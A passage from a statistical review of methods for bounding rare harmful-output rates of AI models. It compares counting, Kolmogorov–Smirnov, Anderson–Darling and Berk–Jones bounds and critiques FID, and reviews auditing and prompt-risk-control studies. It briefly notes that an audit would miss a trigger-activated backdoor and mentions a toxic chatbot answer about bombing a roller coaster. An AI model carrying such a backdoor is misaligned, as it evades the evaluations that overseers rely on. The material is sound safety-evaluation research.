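An increase in failures is harder to detect when the reference model also fails in the same way. Kontorovich contrasts the previous example with two rates that also differ by 1/n but lie on either side of one half, where the distance is at most 1/√n. With 10,000 outputs, an increase from 0 to 0.01% gives a distance of 0.63, an increase from 1% to 1.01% gives about 0.04, and an increase of the same size around 50% gives at most 0.01. More generally, *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) puts the n-output distance between √n × e and n × e for small e, up to constant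 factors. A failure that the reference never produces is at the upper end of that range, but even there the power at e = 10⁻⁶ is only 0.06.

### Why counting is hard to beat

The same argument constrains confidence bounds. Take any procedure that gives a valid 95% upper bound on the failure rate for every possible output distribution, and apply it to a model P that never produces harmful output. Let r be the probability that the procedure reports a bound below e.

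Now suppose the model is really Q, so that its harmful-output rate is e. With probability (1 − e)ⁿ, the sample contains nothing from B and is distributed like a sample from P. The procedure therefore reports a limit below the true rate with probability at least r(1 − e)ⁿ. A valid procedure can be wrong at most 5% of the time, so

r ≤ 0.05/(1 − e)ⁿ

With n = 10,000 and e = 10⁻⁶, r is at most 5.05%. A valid procedure can therefore only rarely report a limit below one in a million from a sample of this size, even if the model is perfectly harmless. It can report a limit below e after every clean sample (r = 1) only if (1 − e)ⁿ is 0.05 or less. The smallest such e is the exact binomial bound, about 0.03%.

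Near misses don't change this result, because Q produces them in almost the same proportions as P. They can lower the bound only if the evaluator makes an assumption that rules out some of these mixtures, such as a smooth curve linking the frequency of scores just below the threshold to the rate above it. Without such an assumption, changing the weight on the tail can't lower the bound.

### Turning a test into a bound

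A goodness-of-fit test can still produce a valid upper limit. A passed test shows only that the reference is one of the distributions compatible with the sample, and others in that set may have much higher harmful-output rates. The evaluator therefore needs to find the worst of them:

1. Apply the test to every possible distribution function F, treating each in turn as the null hypothesis.
2. Keep every F that the test doesn't reject.
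3. Report the largest value of 1 − F(u) among them, where u is the harm threshold.

This procedure is called inversion. A test at the 5% level rejects the true F in at most 5% of samples. In the rest, the true F is in the set, so the largest tail probability in the set is at least as large as the true one.

The tests depend only on the position of each score under F, so nobody has to check infinitely many distributions one by one. If no score exceeds u, it remains to find how low the position of the highest score can be before the test rejects. If that position is 1 − e, a share e of outputs under F score above every score in the sample. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses inversion to bound several summaries of a model's losses at once.

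### Bounds from 10,000 clean outputs

Consider a sample of 10,000 outputs with none above the threshold.

**Anderson–Darling.** In the computing formula, each ordered score contributes its own term, and the i-th term fits best when the score has position (2i − 1)/2n. A candidate F that puts a share e above the sample can leave most scores at these ideal positions. It has to squeeze the rest together at 1 − e. For continuous scores, this is the best fit available, and it raises the statistic by

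n ∫ (1 − t)²/(t(1 − t)) dt, from 1 − e to 1, which is n[−ln(1 − e) − e] ≈ ne²/2

The test does not reject this F as long as ne²/2 is at most 2.492. With n = 10,000, the largest share of harmful outputs that meets this condition is e = √(4.984/10,000), or about 2.2%. At a million outputs a day, that would be about 22,000 harmful outputs.

**One-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov.** Here the evaluator needs only to limit how far the empirical function Fₙ can rise above F. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality does this for any F, including one with tied scores:

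Pr(max [Fₙ(x) − F(x)] > c/√n) ≤ exp(−2c²)

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a version with a less exact constant in 1956. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) recounts that Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured the form above in 1958 and that Massart proved it in 1990, with a mild restriction on the failure probability. Reeve removes this restriction, though it doesn't matter at the 5% level. Setting exp(−2c²) to 0.05 gives c = 1.224. Because Fₙ(u) = 1 in a clean sample, the harmful-output rate is at most 1.224/√10,000, or about 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

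**Berk–Jones.** If the highest score has position 1 − e, the chance that all n outputs fall at or below it is (1 − e)ⁿ. The Berk–Jones test rejects F when this chance is below its critical value, s. The bound is therefore 1 − s^(1/n), or about ln(1/s)/n, which is the counting bound with s in place of 0.05.

Gontscharuk, Landwehr and Finner (2016), in *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels*, show that s must lie between 0.05/n and 0.05, so the bound for 10,000 outputs is between 0.03% and 0.12%. Their exact one-sided values of s are 0.00246 for 100 observations, 0.00145 for 500 and 0.00122 for 1,000, so s falls much more slowly than 1/n.

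*Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands* (Weine, McPeek and Abney, 2021) reports that the usual large-sample formula for s is still inaccurate at 10,000 observations. Its corrected formula for the two-sided test implies a critical value of about 0.00033 on each side. The previous section used the uncorrected value, 0.0006, but the difference doesn't change the number of outliers that Berk–Jones needs at d = 10⁻⁶. A one-sided test can use a larger s because it puts its whole 5% on one side. If s continues to fall with sample size, it lies between 0.00033 and 0.00122 at 10,000 observations, and the bound lies between 0.067% and 0.080%. The algorithm by Moscovich and colleagues can compute the exact figure for one-sided tests with up to about 50,000 observations.

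**Counting.** With a threshold fixed in advance, the exact binomial bound is 0.03%.

For the variance-weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, when a share e lies above the sample, the standardised gap just beyond the highest score is √(ne/(1 − e)). With the critical value of 3.529 from Chicheportiche and Bouchaud, the largest share that passes the test is 0.12%.

| Method | 95% upper bound from 10,000 clean outputs | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate equals the bound | Clean outputs needed for a bound of one in a million |
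|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson–Darling | 2.2% | below 10⁻⁹⁷ | 5 trillion |
| One-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 1.2% | below 10⁻⁵³ | 1.5 trillion |
| Variance-weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov, with cutoff | 0.12% | 0.0004% | about 14 million |
| One-sided Berk–Jones | about 0.07% | about 0.1% | about 8 million |
| Counting above a fixed threshold | 0.03% | 5% | 3 million |

The Anderson–Darling and variance-weighted tests in the table are two-sided, which puts them at a slight disadvantage. A two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would give 1.36%, still well below the Anderson–Darling figure.

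The last column differs so much between methods because the first two bounds shrink like 1/√n, while the counting bound shrinks like 1/n and the other two almost as fast. The Anderson–Darling bound is about 74 times the counting bound at 10,000 outputs, and the ratio grows tenfold each time the sample grows a hundredfold.

### Why the tail weight does so little here

Anderson–Darling needed fewer outliers than Kolmogorov–Smirnov to detect a change, but its bound is worse because extra outputs in the tail affect the statistic very differently from missing ones.

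With surplus outliers, the gap between the two distribution functions stays near e up to the outliers, while the weight keeps growing. If the outliers are at a point that only one reference output in a million reaches, this produces the contribution of 12.82ne² calculated earlier.

With unseen mass, the empirical function has already reached 1 while the candidate F is still below it. The gap, 1 − t, goes to zero where the weight is greatest. Its square more than cancels the weight, so the contribution is only 0.5ne². The weight does tighten the bound, since the unweighted Cramér–von Mises statistic, whose 5% critical value is 0.461, would give about 5.2% instead of 2.2%, but both figures are far above 0.03%.

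Simple counts show the asymmetry. In a sample of 10,000, if one output reaches a point that only one in a million reference outputs reach, the count there is 9.9 standard deviations above its expected value. If the harmful-output rate is 0.03%, the evaluator expects three harmful outputs in the same sample, and seeing none is only 1.7 standard deviations below that. A count of zero can be far below expectation only when the evaluator expected many outputs.

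Gontscharuk and colleagues compare tests that take the largest deviation by the "local level" of each ordered observation, which is the chance, under the null hypothesis, that this observation alone causes a rejection. For Kolmogorov–Smirnov, local levels are substantial in the middle of the sample and practically zero at the ends. The third column of the table gives the local level of the highest score for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Berk–Jones tests. A model with a harmful-output rate of 1.2% would produce 10,000 clean outputs less than once in 10⁵³ attempts. A 95% Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still doesn't exclude that rate, because nearly all of the test's permitted 5% of false alarms come from fluctuations among ordinary scores.

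Counting puts the whole 5% on one threshold. Berk–Jones divides it much more evenly over the ordering, so it loses only a factor of about 2.4.

Reeve's theorem applies to any interval of scores. When the interval contains only the threshold u, a clean sample gives F(u) ≥ 0.05^(1/n), which is the counting bound. Reeve also derives a band that covers all scores and narrows in the tail. With its adjustable constant set to 1.05, the band gives an upper bound of about 0.13% on the failure rate after 10,000 clean outputs. Covering every threshold therefore gives a looser bound than counting at one threshold, but it can still be tighter than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound.

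### When a band for every threshold is worth its cost

The inverted tests produce a simultaneous confidence band, meaning that the limits hold at every score at once with 95% confidence. The counting bound is smaller because its 95% confidence applies to only one threshold, which the evaluator has to choose before seeing the scores.

The counting bound can be invalid if an evaluator computes it at many thresholds and then defines harm at whichever one makes the model look best. Each calculation has a 5% chance of error, and choosing among them can raise the chance that the reported bound is wrong. Weine and colleagues warn that when analysts test every ordered observation separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is far higher than for any single test. A simultaneous band avoids this problem because its limits hold at every threshold at once.

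For a short list of thresholds, the Bonferroni correction gives a tighter bound than Berk–Jones. The evaluator chooses m thresholds in advance and divides the permitted 5% equally among them. If no outputs score above any of the thresholds, the bound is about ln(m/0.05)/n. The five-score judge used by Angell and colleagues allows only four thresholds. Covering all four with 10,000 clean outputs gives a bound of 0.044%, compared with about 0.07% for Berk–Jones. Berk–Jones becomes the better choice somewhere between 40 and 150 thresholds, depending on the exact value of s.

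An upper bound on how often outputs score above one threshold also holds for any higher threshold, because every output above the higher threshold is also above the lower one. For example, a bound of 0.03% at 0.5 also applies at 0.8. An evaluator who fixes the lowest threshold of interest beforehand can therefore report the same bound for all higher ones.

A band makes most sense when a judge gives finely graded scores and different users will later choose their own definitions of harm. In that case, Berk–Jones is a much better basis for the band than Anderson–Darling or ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) traces Berk–Jones bands to Owen's 1995 work and describes a later refinement by Dümbgen and Wellner.

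An ordinary band doesn't account for choosing the model after seeing the data. Suppose a developer evaluates 20 versions on 10,000 outputs each and releases one with no harmful outputs. Dividing the 5% error probability among the 20 versions raises the counting bound for the released model from 0.03% to 0.06%. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* provides bands that remain valid however the developer uses the data to choose, in the sense that it controls the expected share of selected models whose bands fail. For one model selected from 20, the half-width of the paper's standard band at n = 10,000 works out to 2.2%. The ordinary two-sided band, with the error probability divided among the 20 versions, has a half-width of 1.8%, so the more general method isn't necessarily tighter.

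### Equivalence testing needs a tolerance

Often a developer doesn't need an absolute limit, only evidence that an update is no worse than the model it replaces. An equivalence test can support that claim. One form is Zhou's rule, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie inside a tolerance chosen in advance.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and the evaluator claims equivalence only after rejecting it. When only an increase in harm matters, the evaluator can use a non-inferiority test, which needs to rule out an unacceptable difference in that direction alone.

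Suppose two models each produce 10,000 clean outputs. A test for a difference between them has a p-value of 1. The increase in the harmful-output rate can't exceed the new model's own rate, so with 95% confidence the increase is at most 0.03 percentage points. This meets a tolerance of 0.05 points but not one of 0.01. To meet the stricter tolerance with this method, the evaluator would need about 30,000 clean outputs from the new model.

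With 100 clean outputs from each model, the p-value would still be 1, but the limit would be 3%. Developers have an incentive to collect less data if they treat non-rejection as success, and more if they have to demonstrate equivalence.

The two approaches can also disagree in very large samples. Suppose the old and new models each produce 100 million outputs, and 10,000 of the old model's outputs are harmful compared with 10,500 of the new model's. The difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.0005. But the increase is only 0.0005 percentage points, and its 95% upper limit is about 0.0007, well below a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points. The evaluator can reasonably say both that the new model is worse and that the difference is acceptably small.

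The tolerance should apply to the harmful-output rate. A tolerance on the largest gap between two score distributions limits the change in the rate, because p = 1 − F(u). But a gap of 1%, which would look tiny on a plot of the two curves, allows the rate to rise from zero to 1%, or 10,000 harmful outputs a day for a model that produces a million.

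## Experiments: detecting differences that means and covariances miss

Researchers have applied whole-distribution tests to real generative models, mostly to catch differences that the usual summary statistics miss rather than to bound failure rates. The usual summary for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and several experiments begin with its weaknesses.

### How FID works

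To compute FID, an evaluator runs real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and keeps 2,048 numbers, called features, for each image. The evaluator then calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is the squared distance between two Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances as the data, so lower is better. With one feature, it reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (2025) points out that FID ignores valuable information about the tails.

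Chen proves that every score computed only from means and covariances has this problem. For any distribution that varies at all and has a finite covariance, another distribution has the same mean and covariance. If the original isn't Gaussian, one example is the Gaussian with that mean and covariance. If the original is a standard normal distribution, a variable equally likely to be −1 or 1 has the same mean and variance.

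### A matched-moment example

Suppose a model's severity scores follow a standard normal distribution and outputs above 4.5 are harmful. An update moves 0.1% of outputs to a score of 5. It also shifts the remaining scores down by 0.005 and shrinks their standard deviation to 0.988, so the overall mean and variance stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
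| Harmful outputs per million | 3.4 | about 1,003 |

The harmful-output rate has risen about 300-fold, but the one-dimensional FID is zero. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a common alternative, also compares third moments, so it would detect this change in a large enough sample. It would miss a symmetric version of the change that moved 0.05% of the outputs to 5 and 0.05% to −5, although the harmful-output rate would still rise about 150-fold.

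The Anderson–Darling test also usually misses the update. With 10,000 outputs and the old distribution as a known reference, the update raises the expected statistic from 1 to about 1.43, which is still below the 5% critical value of 2.492. The test rejects in only about one sample in nine. The ten or so outliers account for 0.14 of the roughly 0.43 increase, and small changes to the ordinary scores account for the rest. The expected statistic reaches the critical value at about 35,000 outputs.

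An evaluator who knew that the scores should be normal could do better by fitting the mean and standard deviation to the new sample. The critical value is then about 0.75 and the expected statistic about 0.82, so the test rejects roughly half the time. But real judge scores are rarely normal, and counting scores above 4.5 doesn't require them to be. In 10,000 outputs, the old model would produce at least one such score only 3.3% of the time, while the new one produces ten on average, so the count almost always reveals the change.

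### Noise that scores better than photographs

Chen showed that FID's weakness matters for actual images. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 pixels square, and adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The resulting images were still unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a separate set of real photographs.

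The photographs scored badly partly because 512 images are too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. More images reduce this error, but FID still can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and covariance. In a second experiment, Chen compared real features from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with artificial features that had the same mean and covariance but fell into two clusters. With 2,000 samples in each set, FID was 24.5 for the artificial features and 24.3 for a second set of real ones. With 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99.

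Chen's alternative, ZID, uses three measures of how similar the images within each set are to one another. One is based on nearest-neighbour rankings and the other two on distances at different scales. Each measure yields two numbers, one responding mainly to a shift in the typical image and the other to a change in how spread out the images are. ZID combines the six numbers so that one strong signal is enough to produce a high score, then calculates a p-value by shuffling the set labels.

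The noise images had a ZID score of 17.2, higher than in any of 499 shuffles, while the real photographs scored 0.86, with a p-value of 0.328. Chen cautions that the p-value for the noise images is only descriptive, because the images were fitted to the same photographs used to judge them. This problem does not affect the artificial CIFAR-10 features, which ZID rejected in all 20 repetitions with 2,000 in each set. In a separate check with 200 real images in each set, ZID gave false alarms 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

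Chen altered CIFAR-10 features in eight ways and compared ZID with twelve other methods at detecting the changes, using 200 images per set. FID was best at detecting changes in linear dependence between features, with 87% power, and KID was best at detecting a shift in location. ZID was best at detecting nonlinear dependence, skewness, heavier tails and hidden clusters, and was the only method with at least 70% power for every change. Chen chose the size of each change so that at least one method would usually detect it, so these figures don't show how small a change ZID can detect.

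ZID can also show whether a generator's images are too varied or too alike, which FID cannot. Chen tested this on DiT-XL/2, an image generator with a "guidance" setting that controls how closely it follows the requested category. Across six categories, with 500 images at each setting, average FID was lowest at a guidance of 2 and rose on both sides. ZID showed too much variety at 1 and too little at 2, 4 and 8. It showed the same change from too much to too little variety on a second generator, SiT-XL/2. As Chen reduced the variety of images from BigGAN, an older generator, FID at first improved slightly, while ZID's score worsened steadily.

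### FID, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and kernel tests compared

Stone (2026), in *PTED*, ran a broader comparison of tests. The PTED software uses the energy distance, which compares distances between the two samples with distances within each:

D² = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ from the other. For a single score, D² is twice the integral of the squared gap between the two distribution functions over the score. It lacks the Anderson–Darling weight 1/(F(1 − F)), but unlike a rank test, it depends on how far away an outlier lies. PTED shuffles the labels to get a p-value.

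FID did well when Stone shifted or stretched a normal distribution, as its Gaussian assumption would suggest. It did badly on three other tests, missing a model that copied its training data, the gradual removal of zeros from a set of handwritten digits, and random noise added to CIFAR-10 images.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on only one number per item, so Stone applied it to each image's position along the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. The test was often nearly as sensitive as PTED but never more sensitive, and it failed to detect even the strongest noise in either set of images. A standard kernel test, which compares similarities between items, performed almost identically to PTED except that it missed the copying. None of these four methods rejected a visibly poor fit to a simple two-dimensional pattern.

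Chen and Stone reached different conclusions about missing categories. When Chen removed two of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, FID had 93% power and ZID 85%. The conclusions probably differ because Chen used Inception features, which separate categories well, while Stone used raw pixels and removed only one kind of digit.

In the experiment most relevant to rare harms, which Stone reports without a graph, two samples of 100 points came from the same normal distribution, except that one contained a single outlier. No test rejected the null hypothesis, however extreme the outlier. Stone explains that the other sample might have missed a small, distant cluster that both distributions share. Shuffling the labels puts the outlier in either sample equally often, so its distance provides no evidence about which model produces such outputs.

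### Anderson–Darling on embeddings and generated text

The Anderson–Darling statistic requires scores that can be ranked, but lists of 2,048 features have no natural order. An evaluator can test each feature separately, project the features onto chosen directions, or use a judge to give each output a single severity score.

Testing features separately has two drawbacks. First, 2,048 tests produce many false alarms unless the evaluator uses a stricter critical value. Dividing the 5% error probability equally among the tests raises the critical value from 2.492 to about 9.4. Detection then requires about 81 one-in-a-million outliers among 10,000 outputs instead of 34, even if they all stand out on the same feature. Second, separate tests cannot detect a change in how features depend on one another if each feature's own distribution stays the same, as in one of Chen's eight changes.

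In *Refereeing the Referees*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024) studied both ways of extending one-dimensional tests, averaging the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic over separate features and over random directions. They used simulations with up to 100 dimensions and particle-physics data. These tests were about as sensitive as methods that use all dimensions at once, and required much less computation. They did not include Anderson–Darling in the comparison.

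Other researchers have built replacements for FID in similar ways. *MIND* (2026) uses one-dimensional projections, and the chest X-ray paper compares each feature through a mathematical transform that is more stable than direct tail estimates. Chen tested how often each method could tell a mild change from a severe one. FID was right in 66% of cases, the X-ray method in 78%, MIND in 84% and ZID in 97%.

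Two studies apply Anderson–Darling to embeddings (lists of features produced by a neural network) to check for normality. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of AI-generated video that needs approximately Gaussian features. The researchers tested each of 1,024 features on 40 groups of 250 frames from real videos. For 96.3% of the features, the average statistic was below the critical value of 0.752. Differences between consecutive frames failed the test on every feature until the researchers rescaled them to the same length, after which 98.4% of features passed.

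These passes are weak evidence about rare outputs. A failure that affects one frame in 10,000 would appear in a given group of 250 only 2.5% of the time, and averaging over 40 groups would dilute its effect. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) applied the same kind of test to compressed representations of images, with 9,216 values per dimension. In one example with eight dimensions, all eight passed, but a sample of 9,216 would contain about one such failure on average.

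The experiment closest to testing generated output against a known reference is about detecting watermarks. A watermarking system uses secret random numbers to influence which tokens (words or parts of words) a language model chooses. Anyone with the key to these numbers can compute a score for each token, and the distribution of scores for human-written text is known exactly. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight tests on text from three models. The table gives the share of watermarked passages that three of the tests missed at a low-randomness setting.

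| Watermark and length | Anderson–Darling | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, 200 tokens | 15.5% | 19.5% | 18.5% |
| Gumbel-max, 400 tokens | 4.9% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Inverse-transform, 200 tokens | 33.6% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| Inverse-transform, 400 tokens | 9.3% | 7.4% | 3.6% |

Anderson–Darling was competitive but was the best of the three tests in only one row. A watermark can affect tokens throughout a passage, so tail weighting has no obvious advantage. He et al. left out a popular watermark that gives each token a binary label, because goodness-of-fit tests on binary labels reduce to counting, as they do with harmful/harmless labels.

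### Auditing a language model for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that auditors can run continuously on a model in use. It gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a judge scores both answers between 0 and 1. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier batches how to tell the two sets of scores apart, then "bets" on the next batch. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each pair of scores, b from the original model and b′ from the current one, multiplies that wealth by

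[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

The auditor tolerates a change of up to ε, measured as the largest difference in average φ that any permitted network could find. If the true change is no larger than ε, the bettor cannot expect to gain, and the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and declare that the change exceeds ε as soon as wealth reaches 20.

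An ordinary test gives no such protection against repeated checking. On unchanged models, repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for each of two models and in none for a third. The betting test's rates were 4.2%, 0% and 0%. Each model had only 24 runs, so 8.3% is two false alarms, and the betting test's mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence of its protection than this experiment.

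Richter and colleagues trained three safety-tuned models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. They prompted the models with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead to toxic continuations, and scored the answers with Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 samples per run, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer samples, often only hundreds, to detect versions that had changed more.

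The researchers also trained Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, which raised its average toxicity. They varied the tolerance ε from 0.0038, the measured effect of changing the model's sampling settings, to 0.076, the distance to a version trained to refuse less. With up to 4,000 samples, the test detected all five resulting models every time when ε was low. It detected them less often as ε approached each model's actual distance from the original.

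Even the smallest of these tolerances is large compared with the rates at which rare harms occur. Because φ lies strictly between −½ and ½, changing the scores of 0.38% of outputs moves the average φ by less than 0.0038. An update that made a previously harmless model produce 3,800 harmful outputs per million would therefore be within the tolerance.

Setting ε to zero removes this allowance, but the test still needs several harmful outputs. The same limits on φ mean that one pair of scores cannot double the bettor's wealth. If ordinary answers haven't changed and the original model produces no harmful ones, reaching a wealth of 20 through harmful outputs takes at least five of them. At a rate of one in 10,000, five harmful outputs take about 50,000 outputs to appear on average, and the test needs more while the network is still learning what to bet on.

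### Sensitivity to failures near one in 10,000

None of these experiments tested contamination near one in 10,000. Most changed a large share of the outputs. Stone's lone outlier made up 1% of its sample, and in Chen's experiments that replaced part of a set, the smallest nonzero share was 10%.

The samples were also too small. The n-sample power limit is the highest power any test could achieve with n samples at the 5% level if one output in 10,000 were a new kind of failure.

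| Experiment | Outputs per sample | Average number of failures at one in 10,000 | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, normal distributions | 100 | 0.01 | 6% |
| Chen, altered features | 200 | 0.02 | 7% |
| Stone, images | 2,048 | 0.2 | 23% |
| Richter and colleagues, toxicity | up to 4,000 | up to 0.4 | 36% |
| Chen, largest generator test | 5,000 | 0.5 | 42% |

These limits assume a test that can detect the new failure from a single example. A two-sample test needs about six examples, or about 60,000 outputs per model at this rate. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their audit is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

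## Experiments: guarantees built from goodness-of-fit statistics

Some researchers invert goodness-of-fit statistics, as in the calculations for 10,000 clean outputs, to guarantee that a system's worst results stay within a limit. They then check these guarantees on real systems. Their first experiments, in 2022, were mostly on image and text classification, and later ones covered toxic text from language models. The guarantees usually concern the worst tenth or fifth of results, a far larger fraction than one output in a million.

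### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Most of the guarantees apply to two measures from finance. Value at risk (VaR) at level β is the lowest score that at least a share β of outputs do not exceed:

VaR_β = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ β

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score among the worst 1 − β of outputs:

CVaR_β = [1/(1 − β)] ∫ VaR_t dt, with t running from β to 1

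The three highest of the ten severity scores in the earlier example were 0.20, 0.35 and 0.71. VaR at 0.8 is 0.20, and CVaR at 0.8 is the average of 0.35 and 0.71, or 0.53. If the highest score rose to 0.99, VaR would stay at 0.20 but CVaR would rise to 0.67.

The harmful-output rate p is the share of outputs that score above a fixed threshold u. VaR reverses this by fixing the share and finding the threshold, so a guarantee that VaR at 0.9999 is at most u is the same as a guarantee that p is at most 10⁻⁴.

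A limit on CVaR also implies a limit on the rate. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and CVaR_β is below u. All the outputs above u then belong to the worst 1 − β, and they add at least pu/(1 − β) to its average, so

p ≤ (1 − β) × CVaR_β / u

If CVaR at 0.9 is at most 0.4, for example, no more than 5% of outputs can score above 0.8.

### Quantile Risk Control, step by step

Quantile Risk Control, a method from Snell and colleagues, starts with n independent losses (scores where higher is worse), sorted from lowest to highest.

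1. Choose a one-sided statistic. The statistic assigns a number to each loss, based on its rank i and its position F(x), and takes the smallest of the n numbers. For Kolmogorov–Smirnov, the number is F(x) − i/n. For Berk–Jones, it is the probability that the i-th lowest of n random positions would be no higher than F(x).
2. Find the critical value, which the statistic falls below in at most 5% of samples. As with the earlier tests, this value is the same for every continuous F.
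3. Turn the critical value into a lower limit on F at each of the n losses. All n limits hold together with 95% confidence. Between losses the limit stays flat, and above the highest loss it stays flat until the maximum possible loss, where it jumps to 1.
4. Calculate VaR, CVaR or the mean from this pessimistic curve.

A lower limit on F is an upper limit on every quantile, so the evaluator can choose among these measures after seeing the data.

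With the ten example scores, the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound allows F to be at most 1.224/√10, or 0.387, below the empirical function. The lower limit on F is therefore 0.613 at the highest score, 0.71. This means VaR at 0.6 is at most 0.71, compared with 0.08 in the sample. The bound allows the remaining 38.7% of outputs to have the maximum score of 1, so the upper limit on VaR at 0.8 is 1, which is uninformative.

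The Anderson–Darling statistic doesn't fit this method because it adds up the contributions of all the scores instead of taking the most extreme one. Snell and colleagues mention it as one remedy for Kolmogorov–Smirnov's weakness in the tails, but they build their guarantees on Berk–Jones.

### Truncated Berk–Jones and the MS-COCO results

The Berk–Jones guarantee covers all n limits, but only those near the top affect CVaR at 0.9. Snell and colleagues therefore introduced a truncated Berk–Jones statistic, which leaves the lower-ranked losses out of the minimum. Fewer comparisons then share the permitted 5% error, so the remaining limits can be tighter. A two-sided version for a range such as the 85th to 95th percentiles also leaves out the highest losses, so it is unsuitable for rare harms.

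The researchers tested these statistics on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs showing up to 80 kinds of object. A neural network scored each kind of object, and the system listed those that scored above a cut-off. The loss, from 0 to 1, combined missed objects with wrongly listed ones. Each of 1,000 trials used 500 photographs to calculate the guarantee and 1,500 to check it. The researchers chose among 500 cut-offs, so they divided the allowed 5% error by 500.

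| Statistic | VaR at 0.9: guaranteed | Observed | CVaR at 0.9: guaranteed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.287 | 0.150 | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.179 | 0.134 | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | – | – | 0.419 | 0.207 |
| Single order statistics | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.454 | 0.208 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov guarantee for CVaR is nearly useless because it is close to 1, the maximum possible loss. With an error of 5%/500, its curve allows about 9.6% of photographs to have losses above all 500 in the sample. It assigns these photographs the maximum loss, and they make up 96% of the worst tenth. Berk–Jones allows only between 1.8% and 3.0% of photographs to have losses above the sample, based on Gontscharuk and colleagues' range for its critical value. Truncation also helps, but much less than switching from Kolmogorov–Smirnov to Berk–Jones.

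For VaR, the best guarantee came from a single order statistic, the loss at a rank chosen in advance to be at least as high as the 90th percentile with the required confidence. This is the exact binomial bound in another form, so counting again does best when the evaluator knows beforehand which quantile matters. CVaR depends on many quantiles, so the researchers used a grid of 50 order statistics that shared the permitted error, and the advantage disappeared. For the mean loss, a method designed for means gave an upper bound of 0.055, while Berk–Jones gave 0.088. The observed mean was 0.048.

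The guarantees were also very conservative. None of the CVaR guarantees failed in 1,000 trials, although a 5% error rate would allow 50 failures. One reason is that dividing the 5% among 500 cut-offs is stricter than necessary, since similar cut-offs produce similar losses.

### A toxicity limit for a chatbot

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, applied the same bounds to language models. Their method helps a developer choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each user's message. The developer calculates an upper bound on the chosen risk for each candidate prompt, discards prompts whose bound exceeds a limit, and picks the most helpful of the rest.

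The chatbot experiment compared 20 system prompts on Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, using 3,500 user messages. Detoxify, an automated classifier, gave each answer a toxicity score. The researchers required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers would score no more than 0.05, and used the Berk–Jones statistic to check this requirement.

The prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded the toxicity limit on separate test messages. With that prompt, the model's answer at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb. The most helpful prompt that met the requirement stayed within the limit on the test messages, and with it the model refused the roller coaster request. The two prompts gave very similar instructions, one to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the other to spread positivity, share knowledge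 and be kind. A developer would be unlikely to predict the difference in toxicity from the wording.

This is a useful way to choose between prompts, but the guarantee allows 7.5% of answers to exceed the limit, or 75,000 in a million. It also doesn't limit how toxic those answers are. With the same correction for 20 prompts, a prompt could pass a test based on a simple count with about 220 of its 3,500 answers above 0.05, even if all 220 were as bad as the roller coaster answer. Zollo and colleagues suggest more extreme values of VaR as future work.

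### Correcting for a different mix of prompts

These guarantees require test prompts drawn from the deployment distribution. Zollo and colleagues offer a correction for one kind of mismatch, in which the mix of prompts changes but the distribution of scores for any given prompt stays the same. To use it, the developer needs scored outputs from the old mix and a sample of unscored prompts from the new one.

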